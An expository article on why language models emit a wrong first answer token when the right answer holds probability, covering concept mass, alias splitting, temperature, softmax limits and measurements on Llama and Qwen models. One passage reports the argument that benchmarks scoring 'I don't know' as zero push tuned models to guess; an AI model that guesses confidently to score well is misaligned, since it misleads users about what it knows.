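# Why language models choose a wrong answer token when the right answer is represented

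## How a language model picks an answer token, and how it can pick the wrong one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a factual question piece by piece, and some of its answers are fluent, specific and false. Researchers usually call these hallucinations. Many of them probably occur because the model never learned the fact. For others that explanation looks doubtful, because the model gave the right answer a good share of the probability when it began its reply, or because it answers a reworded question correctly, or because researchers can recover the answer from its internal numbers. There are several competing explanations for these errors, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model gets from a question to a word.

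### From the question to the first token

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral and the model starts to write something else. The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the usual design. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through many layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs each token's vector through a small neural network. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's hidden state at the last layer, so anything it has stored about the cathedral can affect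 the prediction only by reaching that vector.

The final step, the readout, turns this vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, write the score, or logit, of a token v as the inner product of the final hidden state h with a fixed vector w that belongs to the token:

z(v) = h · w(v)

A token therefore scores high when the hidden state points in its direction, and a token with a long vector gets more out of the same alignment. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

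P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum over all tokens u

T is the temperature, and T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged. In the cathedral example, the token "Mos" (presumably the start of "Moscow") has a probability of 0.312, "Saint" 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, which here is "Mos", so the answer is wrong. The probabilities of "Mos" and "Saint", 0.312 and 0.244, correspond to a gap of only about 0.25 between their logits. "Saint" therefore has a selection margin (its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens) of about −0.25. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would produce "Mos" a little under a third of the time. Halving the temperature doubles every gap between logits, which makes "Mos" 1.64 times as probable as "Saint" instead of 1.28 times. As the temperature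 approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues for keeping five stages separate: token history, model state, scores, selection and emitted token. If sampling draws a low-scoring falsehood, the error arose in the selection. Greedy decoding adds no further choice because it always takes the highest-scoring token.

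The model then adds the emitted token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. A high-probability first token can lead to a low-probability continuation. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that step-by-step decoding can therefore end in a wrong answer even when the model gives a right one a higher overall probability.

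The commitment step is the step at which the model emits the first token of its answer. Its position depends partly on training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. In the short-answer tests of Yeom and colleagues, instruction-tuned models answer immediately, but base models often begin with a line break, in which case the probabilities at the first step give little information about the answer. Ruscio and Thompson dealt with the same problem by placing three worked examples before every question. They accepted a model only if more than 70% of its fully correct replies began with an accepted answer token.

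### Models score tokens, readers judge answers

"Saint Basil's" and "St Basil's" are both acceptable answers, but the model has to begin one or the other. Yeom and colleagues measure support for an answer by adding up the probabilities of all first tokens that can begin one of its accepted written forms, or aliases. This sum is called the concept mass. The cathedral's concept mass is 0.501, well above the 0.312 of "Mos", but "Mos" is more probable than any single token that can begin the cathedral's name.

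The aliases come from the question sets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with lists of accepted answers, and NQ-Open contains short questions that people typed into Google. Yeom and colleagues take the aliases for each question, typically 5 to 20, vary the capitalization and leading spaces, and keep the first token of each variant, which usually leaves 12 to 20 tokens. Ruscio and Thompson use PopQA, which also includes aliases and builds its questions from triples of subject, relation and object (a book, "author", a person).

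Conversely, one first token can begin many answers. "Adam" begins both Adam Smith and Adam Levine, but when the answer is Adam Smith, its concept mass includes all of the probability of "Adam". In the cathedral example, "C" could also begin many other names. Without it, the cathedral's total falls to 0.37, only slightly above "Mos". Concept mass reasonably approximates the probability of the answer only if the alias list is nearly complete and rival answers rarely share its first tokens.

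Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2 at the commitment step, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The error is a first-token selection failure if the emitted token doesn't begin any alias of the right answer, as with "Mos". It is a multi-token divergence if the first token does begin one but the continuation names something else, as with Adam Levine.

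### What makes an error confident

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high measured certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is how widely probability spreads across sampled replies grouped by meaning. They look for the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. For one Mistral model, the threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, so the wrong token "Mos", at 0.312, would not count as a confident error.

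Commitment failures and confident errors only partly overlap. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9, the right answer's first tokens have at most 0.1 between them, which is too little for the error to count as a first-token selection failure. An error can have both a first token that probable and a concept mass of 0.2 or more only if it is a multi-token divergence.

A confident wrong answer does not by itself show that a model is faulty. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with a probability of 70% are right, so it still gets about three in ten of them wrong. Confident errors point to a fault if they are more common than the model's probabilities imply, or if the model can supply the right facts elsewhere. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning, but a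 model tuned on preferences between replies was not. *HACK* (2025) examines the second kind of fault by sorting errors by the model's certainty and by whether it has the fact.

### Four senses in which the right answer is "represented"

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from the word "represented", which covers four different findings.

The right answer may be represented in the sense that it has probability at the step where the model commits to an answer. Concept mass uses this sense, and an advantage is that the evidence comes from the same run that produced the wrong answer.

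The right answer may also appear when someone rewords the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. They sample eight replies to each question, and the model passes if more than half of the gradable replies are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. It counts as known only if the model passes all four ordinary questions, two wordings in each direction. Simhi and colleagues instead start with questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly, then add chatty text in front and look for errors.

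But a different prompt produces a different hidden state. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model "secretly" chooses a number and later names 7. The later question has changed the state, so the reply does not show that the earlier state contained a 7. Similarly, a correct reply to a reworded question shows that the model's parameters can yield the fact under some conditions, but not that the answer was present in the run that failed.

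Third, researchers may be able to decode the answer from hidden states. They often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts something from a hidden state. Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the right first token outscored, somewhere in the middle layers, up to eight decoys taken from other answers to the same type of question. Their three decoders flagged broadly similar shares of the failures, but which failures they flagged differed a good deal.

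Finally, a scoring function may rank right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. For example, two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, and if the right answer scores higher in five of them, the knowledge score is 0.83. The scoring function can use the model's output probabilities (external) or its hidden states (internal), and the two can give different results. For some questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 sampled replies, so an answer can be represented in this ranking sense while having almost no probability of being produced.

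None of the four amounts to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used when the model produces its output. A probe can show that a representation is accurate without showing that the model uses it. Ruscio and Thompson warn against reading their own measure as a belief state. There is also no agreed definition of "knows". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), however, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, use it to predict replies to new prompts, and conclude that talk of beliefs is useful for highly capable models. That conclusion rests on a pattern across many prompts, so it does not follow from a concept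 mass of 0.2 on one question.

### Six explanations, and plain ignorance

The candidate explanations are these.

- The decoding rule picks badly. Sampling can draw a token that the scores did not favour, and greedy decoding can take the best single step into a worse answer.
- Alias splitting: the right answer has more probability in total but divides it among several names, and one rival token beats each of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the problem with "computer" and "PC" in multiple-choice tests, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) later gave it a formula, with a condition under which it cannot change the answer.
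- Different answers share a first token. The model emits "Adam" and goes on to the wrong Adam.
- The right token has weak support at the readout and a rival has more. If the rival is more probable than all the right answer's first tokens together, it is a dominant competitor, and regrouping the aliases would not help.
- Training has shaped the scores. Instruction tuning may sharpen the probabilities, that is, concentrate them on fewer tokens, whether or not those tokens are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add an incentive: most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model for such tests encourages guessing.
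- The scorer rejects a right answer. String matching fails on a paraphrase, or on an answer at another level of detail, if the alias list lacks it.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same error. Sharpening, for instance, works by changing the margin at the readout, so evidence of a weak margin is not evidence against an effect of training. Scoring can also mark a wrong answer as correct. Yeom and colleagues accept any reply that contains an accepted alias. Read literally, that rule would accept "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", although they use this pair as an example of a wrong answer.

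All six differ from plain ignorance, where the model never learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. No pattern in the training text lets a model work out a birthday it has not learned, so better decoding would not recover the date. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

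The boundary is less clear when there are few plausible answers. A model guessing blindly among 365 dates gives the right one almost no probability. But a model that has narrowed a question down to four cities, with no idea which is right, may give each a probability of 0.25. If it then names a wrong city, the right one is still above the 0.2 threshold, so the error counts as a commitment failure.

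## Theory: what each explanation predicts

For a given error, arithmetic alone can rule some of the six explanations in or out.

### When the top token is not the top answer

In the cathedral example of Yeom and colleagues, greedy decoding picks "Mos" because it is the most probable single token (0.312). The cathedral has a higher total probability (0.501), but this is split among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131), "St" (0.115) and other alias tokens (0.011 in all). A rule that first added up the probabilities of each answer's tokens would choose the cathedral.

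The general condition needs four quantities. Let a be the probability of the right answer's most probable first token, and A its concept mass. Let r be the probability of the wrong token that greedy decoding emits, and R the total for all first tokens of the wrong answer. Alias splitting explains the error if

a < r ≤ R < A

The rival token has to beat the largest alias, or greedy decoding would not have emitted it. The rival answer's total has to stay below the right answer's total, or the model favours the wrong answer however one counts. (No third answer may have a larger total than A either.)

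R is hard to measure because question sets list aliases only for the right answer. In the cathedral example, the missing aliases cannot change which answer has the higher total, provided the ambiguous "C" counts toward the cathedral. The cathedral then has 0.501 and "Mos" has 0.312, leaving 0.187 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other names for the wrong answer, R would be 0.499. Without "C", the right answer's total is 0.370, and the wrong answer would need only 0.058 of the remaining 0.318 to tie. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* uses similar reasoning for multiple-choice tests, where if the two leading options have 0.55 and 0.35, the 0.1 on unlisted wordings cannot change the winner.

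Yeom and colleagues describe each first-token selection failure by two ratios, a/A and r/A, which are about 0.49 and 0.62 in the example. If r/A is above 1, the emitted token is a dominant competitor, which rules out alias splitting. If r/A is below 1, splitting is possible, but one still needs R to show that it happened, because r/A leaves out the wrong answer's other names.

If the two answers share no first tokens, A and R add up to at most 1. The condition makes R the smaller of the two, so R must be below one half, and r cannot be larger than R. Alias splitting at that step therefore cannot explain a wrong token with a probability above one half.

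The number of first tokens sets a second limit on splitting. If the right answer has k first tokens, their total probability is at most k times that of the most probable one. Splitting can therefore explain the error only if the rival's logit exceeds that token's by less than ln k. The alias sets of Yeom and colleagues usually have 12 to 20 tokens, so a selection margin of −3 or worse excludes splitting. The limit is tighter in practice because most of those tokens have almost no probability. For the cathedral, the gap is 0.25, below the limit of ln(0.501/0.244), or about 0.72.

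Within these limits, splitting an answer's probability among several names can have a large effect. Suppose the right answer has three equally probable names and the wrong answer has one. The right answer can then lose with almost 75% of the probability. At 74%, for example, each of its names has less than 25%, while the wrong answer has 26%. Holtzman and colleagues noted a similar bias in multiple-choice scoring, which favours answers with few paraphrases.

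### What temperature can and cannot change

Temperature divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps their order. If "Mos" has a higher logit than "Saint" at T = 1, it does at every temperature, so greedy decoding always picks "Mos" over "Saint". Greedy decoding also gives the same multi-token answer at every temperature, because the order stays the same at each step.

Uniform sharpening can therefore explain why an error is confident, but not why greedy decoding chose that token. Halving the temperature squares all the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the leftover 0.187 in the cathedral example is spread thinly over many tokens, "Mos" goes from 0.312 to about 0.52. Greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer as before, but it would now count as a confident error by the 0.5 threshold that Simhi and colleagues found for one model. The change matters more under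 sampling, since the model would now produce "Mos" about half the time.

Changing the temperature can change the order of answers even though it keeps the order of tokens. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability before renormalization. Squaring the 0.312 for "Mos" gives 0.0973, while squaring the probabilities of the cathedral's first tokens separately and adding them gives only 0.0900. "Mos" is therefore more probable than all the cathedral's first tokens together, and a case of alias splitting has become a case of a dominant competitor. The ratio a/A rises from 0.49 to 0.66, and r/A from 0.62 to 1.08.

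Yeom and colleagues report that both ratios are higher in large instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but uniform sharpening alone would also raise both ratios. A shift from split aliases to dominant competitors therefore does not by itself show that tuning changed which token the model prefers. Showing that requires checking whether the two models rank the tokens differently for the same question.

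If the readout adds no separate constant for each token, lengthening the final hidden state without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Reordering the logits therefore requires a change in either the direction of the hidden state or the token vectors.

Ruscio and Thompson give a useful way to think about such changes. They split the final hidden state h into its average over many questions, h̄, and the deviation for the question at hand. With w(g) for the vector of the right token and w(v) for that of the rival, the margin between them splits exactly in the same way:

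margin = (w(g) − w(v)) · h̄ + (w(g) − w(v)) · (h − h̄)

The first term is a baseline, which is the same for every question where the model chooses between these two tokens. It tends to favour common tokens, since part of a token's baseline score correlates with the logarithm of its frequency. The second term is the evidence specific to the question. With invented numbers, a rare right name might have a baseline of −2.0 against a common wrong one and gain 1.5 from the question, for a total of −0.5. Halving the temperature would double this to −1.0. Training that raised either term by 0.6 at the original temperature would reverse the choice.

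### Answers of several tokens

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely answer when every answer has only one name. In a hypothetical example, the question asks for a city and the right answer is Boston.

| First token | Probability | Continuation | Probability given the first token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.52 | York | 0.45 | 0.234 |
| New | 0.52 | Jersey | 0.30 | 0.156 |
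| New | 0.52 | Orleans | 0.25 | 0.130 |
| Boston | 0.40 | end of answer | 0.95 | 0.380 |

Greedy decoding emits "New", then "York", an answer with probability 0.234. The model assigns 0.380 to the right answer, Boston, well ahead of any other. The error occurs because greedy decoding must choose the first token when the probability of "New" still includes all three places that begin with it.

The example also shows a limit of the one-half rule. "New" has a probability of 0.52, which rules out alias splitting. Boston is still the most likely whole answer, because the 0.52 is divided among several answers, each with less than 0.38. A high first-token probability is evidence that the model favours a wrong answer only if most of that probability belongs to one answer.

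An answer's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its accepted written forms, each taken as a complete string. The alias-splitting condition also applies to these sums, with whole strings in place of first tokens. An answer could therefore lose both at the first step, because its probability is split among several names, and at the second, because of the continuation.

If the right answer had been New Orleans, the first token would have been acceptable and the error would have come at the second, making this a multi-token divergence. New Orleans is less probable than New York in this case, so no rule for comparing whole answers would correct the error.

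### How closely concept mass follows the probability of the answer

New Orleans has a concept mass of 0.52 in this example and a whole-answer probability of only 0.13. Yeom and colleagues give a bound on discrepancies of this kind. They assume that the model implicitly picks an answer and then picks a token with which to begin it. P(c) is the probability that it picks the right answer c, which nobody can observe directly. The bound is

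|concept mass − P(c)| ≤ (1 − γ) + (K − 1)ε

Here γ is the probability that the model, having picked the right answer, begins it with a token on the alias list, so 1 − γ is the error from missing aliases. Each other answer also has some probability of beginning with a token on the list when the model picks it, and the leakage ε is the largest of these probabilities. K is the number of candidate answers.

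The factor K − 1 often makes the bound useless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the list covers 95% of the ways to begin the right answer, that leakage is at most 2%, and that there are 50 candidate answers. The bound is then 0.05 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.03, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The proof contains a much better result. Concept mass has to lie between γP(c) and P(c) + (1 − P(c))ε, whatever the number of candidates. Rearranging gives a range for the quantity of interest:

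(concept mass − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ P(c) ≤ concept mass/γ

With the same numbers and a concept mass of 0.5, P(c) lies between 0.49 and 0.53.

Shared first tokens are harder to deal with. If a single rival always begins with a listed token, as New York does with "New", then ε is 1 and the lower limit disappears. Even moderate leakage is serious near the cut-off for commitment failures. If ε is 0.2, the concept mass can be 0.2 even when the model gives the right answer no probability (P(c) = 0). The actual error is often smaller than this worst case, because it depends on how much probability the model gives the leaking rivals.

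Yeom and colleagues acknowledge the problem for multi-token divergences, where openings such as "Sir" or "Saint" may belong to many answers. They see their analysis of first-token selection failures as unaffected, but the problem seems to apply there too. In those failures, the emitted token is outside the alias list, but the probability mass on the list can still come from other answers, as with "C" in the cathedral example. In both groups, a high concept mass is best read as a rough upper limit on the model's support for the answer, unless someone has checked which answers the listed tokens lead to.

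### Tokens that can never rank first

In the extreme case of weak support at the readout, the right token cannot get the highest score whatever the hidden state is. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that this happens to any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the other token vectors. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all those other vectors. A two-dimensional example is a token vector that lies inside the triangle formed by three others.

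The reason is short. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of vectors on it, w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …, where the weights are positive and sum to one. Its logit is the inner product with the hidden state, so it is the same weighted average of the other logits. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. If the corner tokens score 4, 1 and −2, a token in the exact middle scores 1, and turning the hidden state to favour the middle token raises at least one corner by as much or more. (Constants added to individual tokens can change this.)

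An inside token can still have a substantial probability, up to one half. It would then look exactly like a right answer that the model represents but never outputs.

The underlying cause is that hidden states have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. A translation model may have 30,000 tokens and hidden states of about 1,000 numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the hidden state has too few dimensions, there are contexts in which the model cannot match the true distribution of next tokens, however good the rest of the network is. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains the same limit through rankings. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but with two dimensions and no added constants, the model can produce only 12 of them. A token can never rank first if the model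 cannot produce any order that puts it on top.

Demeter and colleagues found such tokens in small models of an older, recurrent design. In a model with 50 dimensions, the 500 words inside the hull that reached the highest probabilities on the training text had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding words on the hull. With 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%, and the method flagged about a third as many words as inside the hull. Their test was approximate, and they could not run an exact one at these sizes.

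Grivas and colleagues tested whether models have tokens that can never rank first, whatever the hidden state. Their method first searches for a hidden state that ranks a given token first, which settles most cases quickly. For the remaining tokens, it uses linear programming to find such a state or prove that none exists. None of the 7 language models they tested had a token that could never rank first. Of 143 translation models, 13 did, but the tokens were mostly single characters and fragments left over from text processing. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and again found no such tokens.

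Results for more recent models are mostly similar. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) found no tokens that could never be the sole top-scoring token in Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.1-70B at full precision. Qwen2.5-1.5B had 2,233, but 2,212 of these had vectors identical to another token's, so they could tie for the highest score but never hold it alone. Rounding the output weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, created between 221 and 287 such tokens in the 70B Llama model, depending on the setting. Of the 287, 254 were reserved tokens that ordinary text does not use.

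Rounding can do more damage in other languages. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, rounding the output weights to 8 bits kept 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens from being chosen, although the model's score on a Thai reading test did not fall. Yeom and colleagues ran their smaller Qwen models in the 4-bit NF4 format, but according to Pappalardo, software using this format often leaves the output weights at higher precision.

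This strict limit is therefore unlikely to explain many wrong answers to English trivia questions. It is also easy to check for a particular token. If greedy decoding ever emits "Saint" as the clear winner in any context, the vector for "Saint" is not inside the hull.

Two weaker limits remain. First, Pappalardo notes that a token may rank first only at hidden states that the network never produces from real input, and Grivas and colleagues suspect that some tokens are hard to reach for this reason. Second, some combinations of tokens cannot rank highest together. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) summarises a result by Chang and McCallum that shows this, using king, queen, woman and man as the example. If the four vectors form a parallelogram, so that king minus man equals queen minus woman, then the logits of "king" and "woman"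 always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". Each word can rank first, but "king" and "woman" can never both outrank the other two. When two answers are both likely, a model may therefore have to give probability to a third.

### Predictions

The table below compares the explanations on five kinds of evidence. "Grouping aliases" means choosing the answer whose first tokens have the largest total. The predictions in the base model column apply when comparing the two models at the steps where each commits to an answer.

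Suppose that, at the readout, the right token g trails a rival token v by m logits. The smallest change to the final hidden state that closes this gap points along w(g) − w(v) and has length m/‖w(g) − w(v)‖. A slightly larger change in that direction puts g ahead of v, though a third token may still win. The experimenter uses the right answer to choose the direction, so a large enough change can make even a model that does not know the answer emit the right first token. The informative results are how small a change is enough and whether the model then completes the answer correctly. Ruscio and Thompson also caution that edits to the final state do not by themselves identify what caused the weak support for the right token earlier in the network.

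Some cells contain no firm prediction, and more than one row can apply to the same error.

| Explanation | Rival's probability | Grouping aliases | Rewording the question | Base model's choice | Edits at the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Sampling: may be below the right token's. Greedy: highest at the first step, but the whole wrong answer is less probable than the right one | No help by itself; greedy decoding can correct sampling errors, and comparing whole answers can correct greedy ones | After a sampling error, asking again in the same words may work as well | Same risk under the same rule | Sampling: no push needed if the right token already leads. Greedy: a push at the first step can work |
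| Alias splitting | Above the largest alias, below the right answer's total, and under 0.5 | Corrects the choice | Helps if the new wording favours one name | Same error, unless the base model favours one name more strongly | A push of less than ln k in logits is enough, for k alias tokens |
| Shared first token | The wrong answer pulls ahead only after the first token, which may itself be above 0.5 | No change, because the emitted token already counts for the right answer | Helps if it brings out a name with a distinctive beginning | No firm prediction | Must act at the step where the two names part |
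| Weak support at the readout | May exceed the right answer's total, and may exceed 0.5 | No help against a dominant competitor | May help, because it changes the hidden state | No firm prediction | A push slightly larger than the gap works, unless a third token wins |
| Training effects | Uniform sharpening: higher than in the base model. Reordering: no fixed value | Helps less after sharpening | If tuning rewarded guessing, inviting "I don't know" should reduce errors | Uniform sharpening: same token. Reordering: may be a different token | Rescaling all logits changes nothing; reversing the reordering restores the base model's choice |
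| Scoring error | No limit, because the supposed rival is a right answer | Adding the missing name corrects the score and leaves the reply as it was | Equivalent replies, which the scorer may again reject | May give an equivalent reply, with the same scoring error | Replaces one right name with another |

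## Measurements of the probabilities at the answer token

Several of these predictions are easy to check, because anyone who runs an open model can record its probabilities at the step where it begins an answer. In May 2026, Yeom and colleagues published such measurements for 18 models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models include a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each of nine sizes, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

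### Questions, alias tokens and the cut-off

Each model answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open with greedy decoding. (One appendix gives 3,000 per question set, but the paper's error counts fit 3,000 in total.) The researchers saved the 50 most probable tokens at the commitment step. They counted a reply as wrong unless it contained an accepted alias, so refusals and empty replies also counted as errors.

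Yeom and colleagues left spellings in all capitals out of their sets of alias tokens because a single capital letter can begin too many names. They also left out spellings that start with a line break, because every answer would then share the line-break token.

The sets can still include tokens that fit many answers, such as "C" in the cathedral's set. "The" is among the most common first tokens in the replies of the two smallest Qwen models. If an accepted alias begins with "The", all of that token's probability counts toward the right answer, whatever the model writes next.

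### How many errors are commitment failures

In the nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong replies are commitment failures, meaning the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2. This share rises with model size in both families. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, instead shows how often the reply is wrong when the right answer has a concept mass of at least 0.2.

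| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong replies | Commitment failures | Share of wrong replies | Error rate at concept mass ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 466 | 17% | 62% |
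| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 589 | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 43% |

In the Llama family, the number of questions on which models misfire rises with size, from 401 to 780, but the rate falls. The 70B model gives the right answer a concept mass of 0.2 or more on 2,068 questions, compared with 804 for the 1B model, and it gets a larger share of them right. Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that larger models "misfire more often on what they know" is therefore true only of the number of questions.

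Commitment failures make up a rising share of errors for two reasons that contribute about equally. Their number grows, and the number of all other errors falls from 2,158 to 879. If the 70B model had only as many commitment failures as the 1B model, they would still make up 31% of its errors.

The share also rises with model size at cut-offs other than 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.1, it is 27% for the 1B Llama model and 54% for the 70B one, and at 0.4 it is 7% and 37%. The choice of cut-off does affect the size of the share, especially for small models. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 removes more than half of the 1B model's commitment failures but only a fifth of the 70B model's. Many of the small models' failures are therefore close to the cut-off, where a little probability from other answers with the same first tokens is enough to push a case above it.

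The 72B model in the Qwen series belongs to an older generation than the four smaller ones, so any difference between it and them may be due to generation as well as size.

### The errors of one large model

Llama-3.1-70B Instruct had the highest accuracy, 44.7%, and the highest share of commitment failures. The table below breaks down its 3,000 replies. The counts in the last two rows are approximate because their split comes from a reported percentage.

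| Outcome | Replies | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contains an accepted alias | 1,341 | |
| Wrong, concept mass below 0.2 | 879 | 53% |
| Wrong, first token begins no alias | 170 | 10% |
| Wrong, first token fits but the second fits no alias | about 104 | 6% |
| Wrong, first two tokens fit an alias | about 506 | 31% |

The simplest explanation for the 879 errors with little concept mass is that the model does not know the answer. However, the model might still give the answer if the question were worded differently, or the measured concept mass might be low because an alias of the answer is missing.

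The paper's main argument is about selection failures, but only 170 of the 780 commitment failures are first-token selection failures like the cathedral example. The other 610 are multi-token divergences.

### Alias splitting in the selection failures

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Yeom and colleagues write that correct replies concentrate probability on one form, or alias, of the answer, while wrong replies spread it over several. They compared 128 selection failures with 840 correct replies from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct. The most probable alias token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct replies. The abstract describes the two groups as matched in their support for the right answer. If they were matched, the rest of that support in the failures would have to be on other aliases.

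But the groups share only a minimum concept mass, so replies with 0.21 and 0.99 both qualify. An appendix to the same paper reports average concept masses of about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct replies, almost the same as the averages for the top alias alone. The failures therefore have about a third as much probability on the right answer, and in both groups nearly all of it is on one token. Yeom and colleagues accept in that appendix that the gap comes mostly from the difference in total probability, and that splitting the probability across tokens plays a secondary role.

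Part of the gap also follows from how the groups are defined. In a selection failure, the wrong token is more probable than every alias token, so the top alias token must have a probability below one half. In a correct reply, the top token is usually an alias, and its probability has no such limit. A large gap would therefore appear even if every answer had only one name.

Another of their statistics measures dispersal directly, as an effective number of aliases. It is the square of the concept mass divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of the alias tokens. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability and k if k tokens share it equally. It is about 2.8 for the cathedral example. The median is 1.10 in the 128 failures and 1.02 in the correct replies. The failures are slightly more dispersed, but in a typical failure, unlike in the cathedral example, one token has nearly all of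 the concept mass.

The two ratios from the previous section separate the explanations better. The ratio a/A is near 1 when there is almost nothing to regroup, and r/A is above 1 when the wrong token is a dominant competitor. The table gives the medians of both ratios over each model's selection failures.

| Model | Top alias / concept mass | Wrong token / concept mass | Failures with at least 95% of the mass on one alias token |
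|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.66 | 0.99 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 0.81 | 1.13 | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B base | 0.76 | 1.11 | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 | 81.6% |

Yeom and colleagues interpret these figures as a shift in why the right answer loses. In small models and base models, it loses because its probability is split among its aliases. In large instruction-tuned models, the aliases have collapsed into one, and a single wrong token has a higher probability. The direction of the shift is clear in the Llama models, but three of the Qwen base models have only 13 to 42 selection failures each, too few for their medians to mean much. Uniform sharpening alone could produce such a shift.

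The starting point of the shift is less clear than the paper suggests. The median of the second ratio is above 1 in every instruction-tuned model. Even in the smallest of them, the wrong token is more probable than all the right answer's first tokens combined in more than half of the selection failures, and alias splitting cannot explain those failures. Only the 1B Llama base model has a median below 1, and only slightly.

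This puts a rough ceiling on alias splitting at the first token. In Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, it can account for at most half of the 170 selection failures, or about 5% of all errors. The real share is probably well below that, since two thirds of those failures have nearly all the concept mass on one token. Grouping the tokens before choosing would test this directly, but that experiment belongs with the changed decoding rules. The ceiling assumes a complete alias list, because a missing name makes the concept mass look smaller than it is and could hide some splitting.

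Wrong tokens also become more probable as models get larger. Their average probability in selection failures rises from 0.33 to 0.49 across the instruction-tuned Llama models, and from 0.31 to 0.57 across the Qwen ones. The 0.57 average is above 0.5, the maximum that alias splitting allows.

### Probability on "Adam" is not probability on Adam Smith

In a multi-token divergence, much of the first token's probability may belong to other answers that start with the same token, as it did with "New" and New Orleans. In an invented example, "Adam" has a probability of 0.6 and "Smith" follows it with a probability of 0.25. The full name then has a probability of only 0.15, below the cut-off of 0.2, but the error still counts as a commitment failure.

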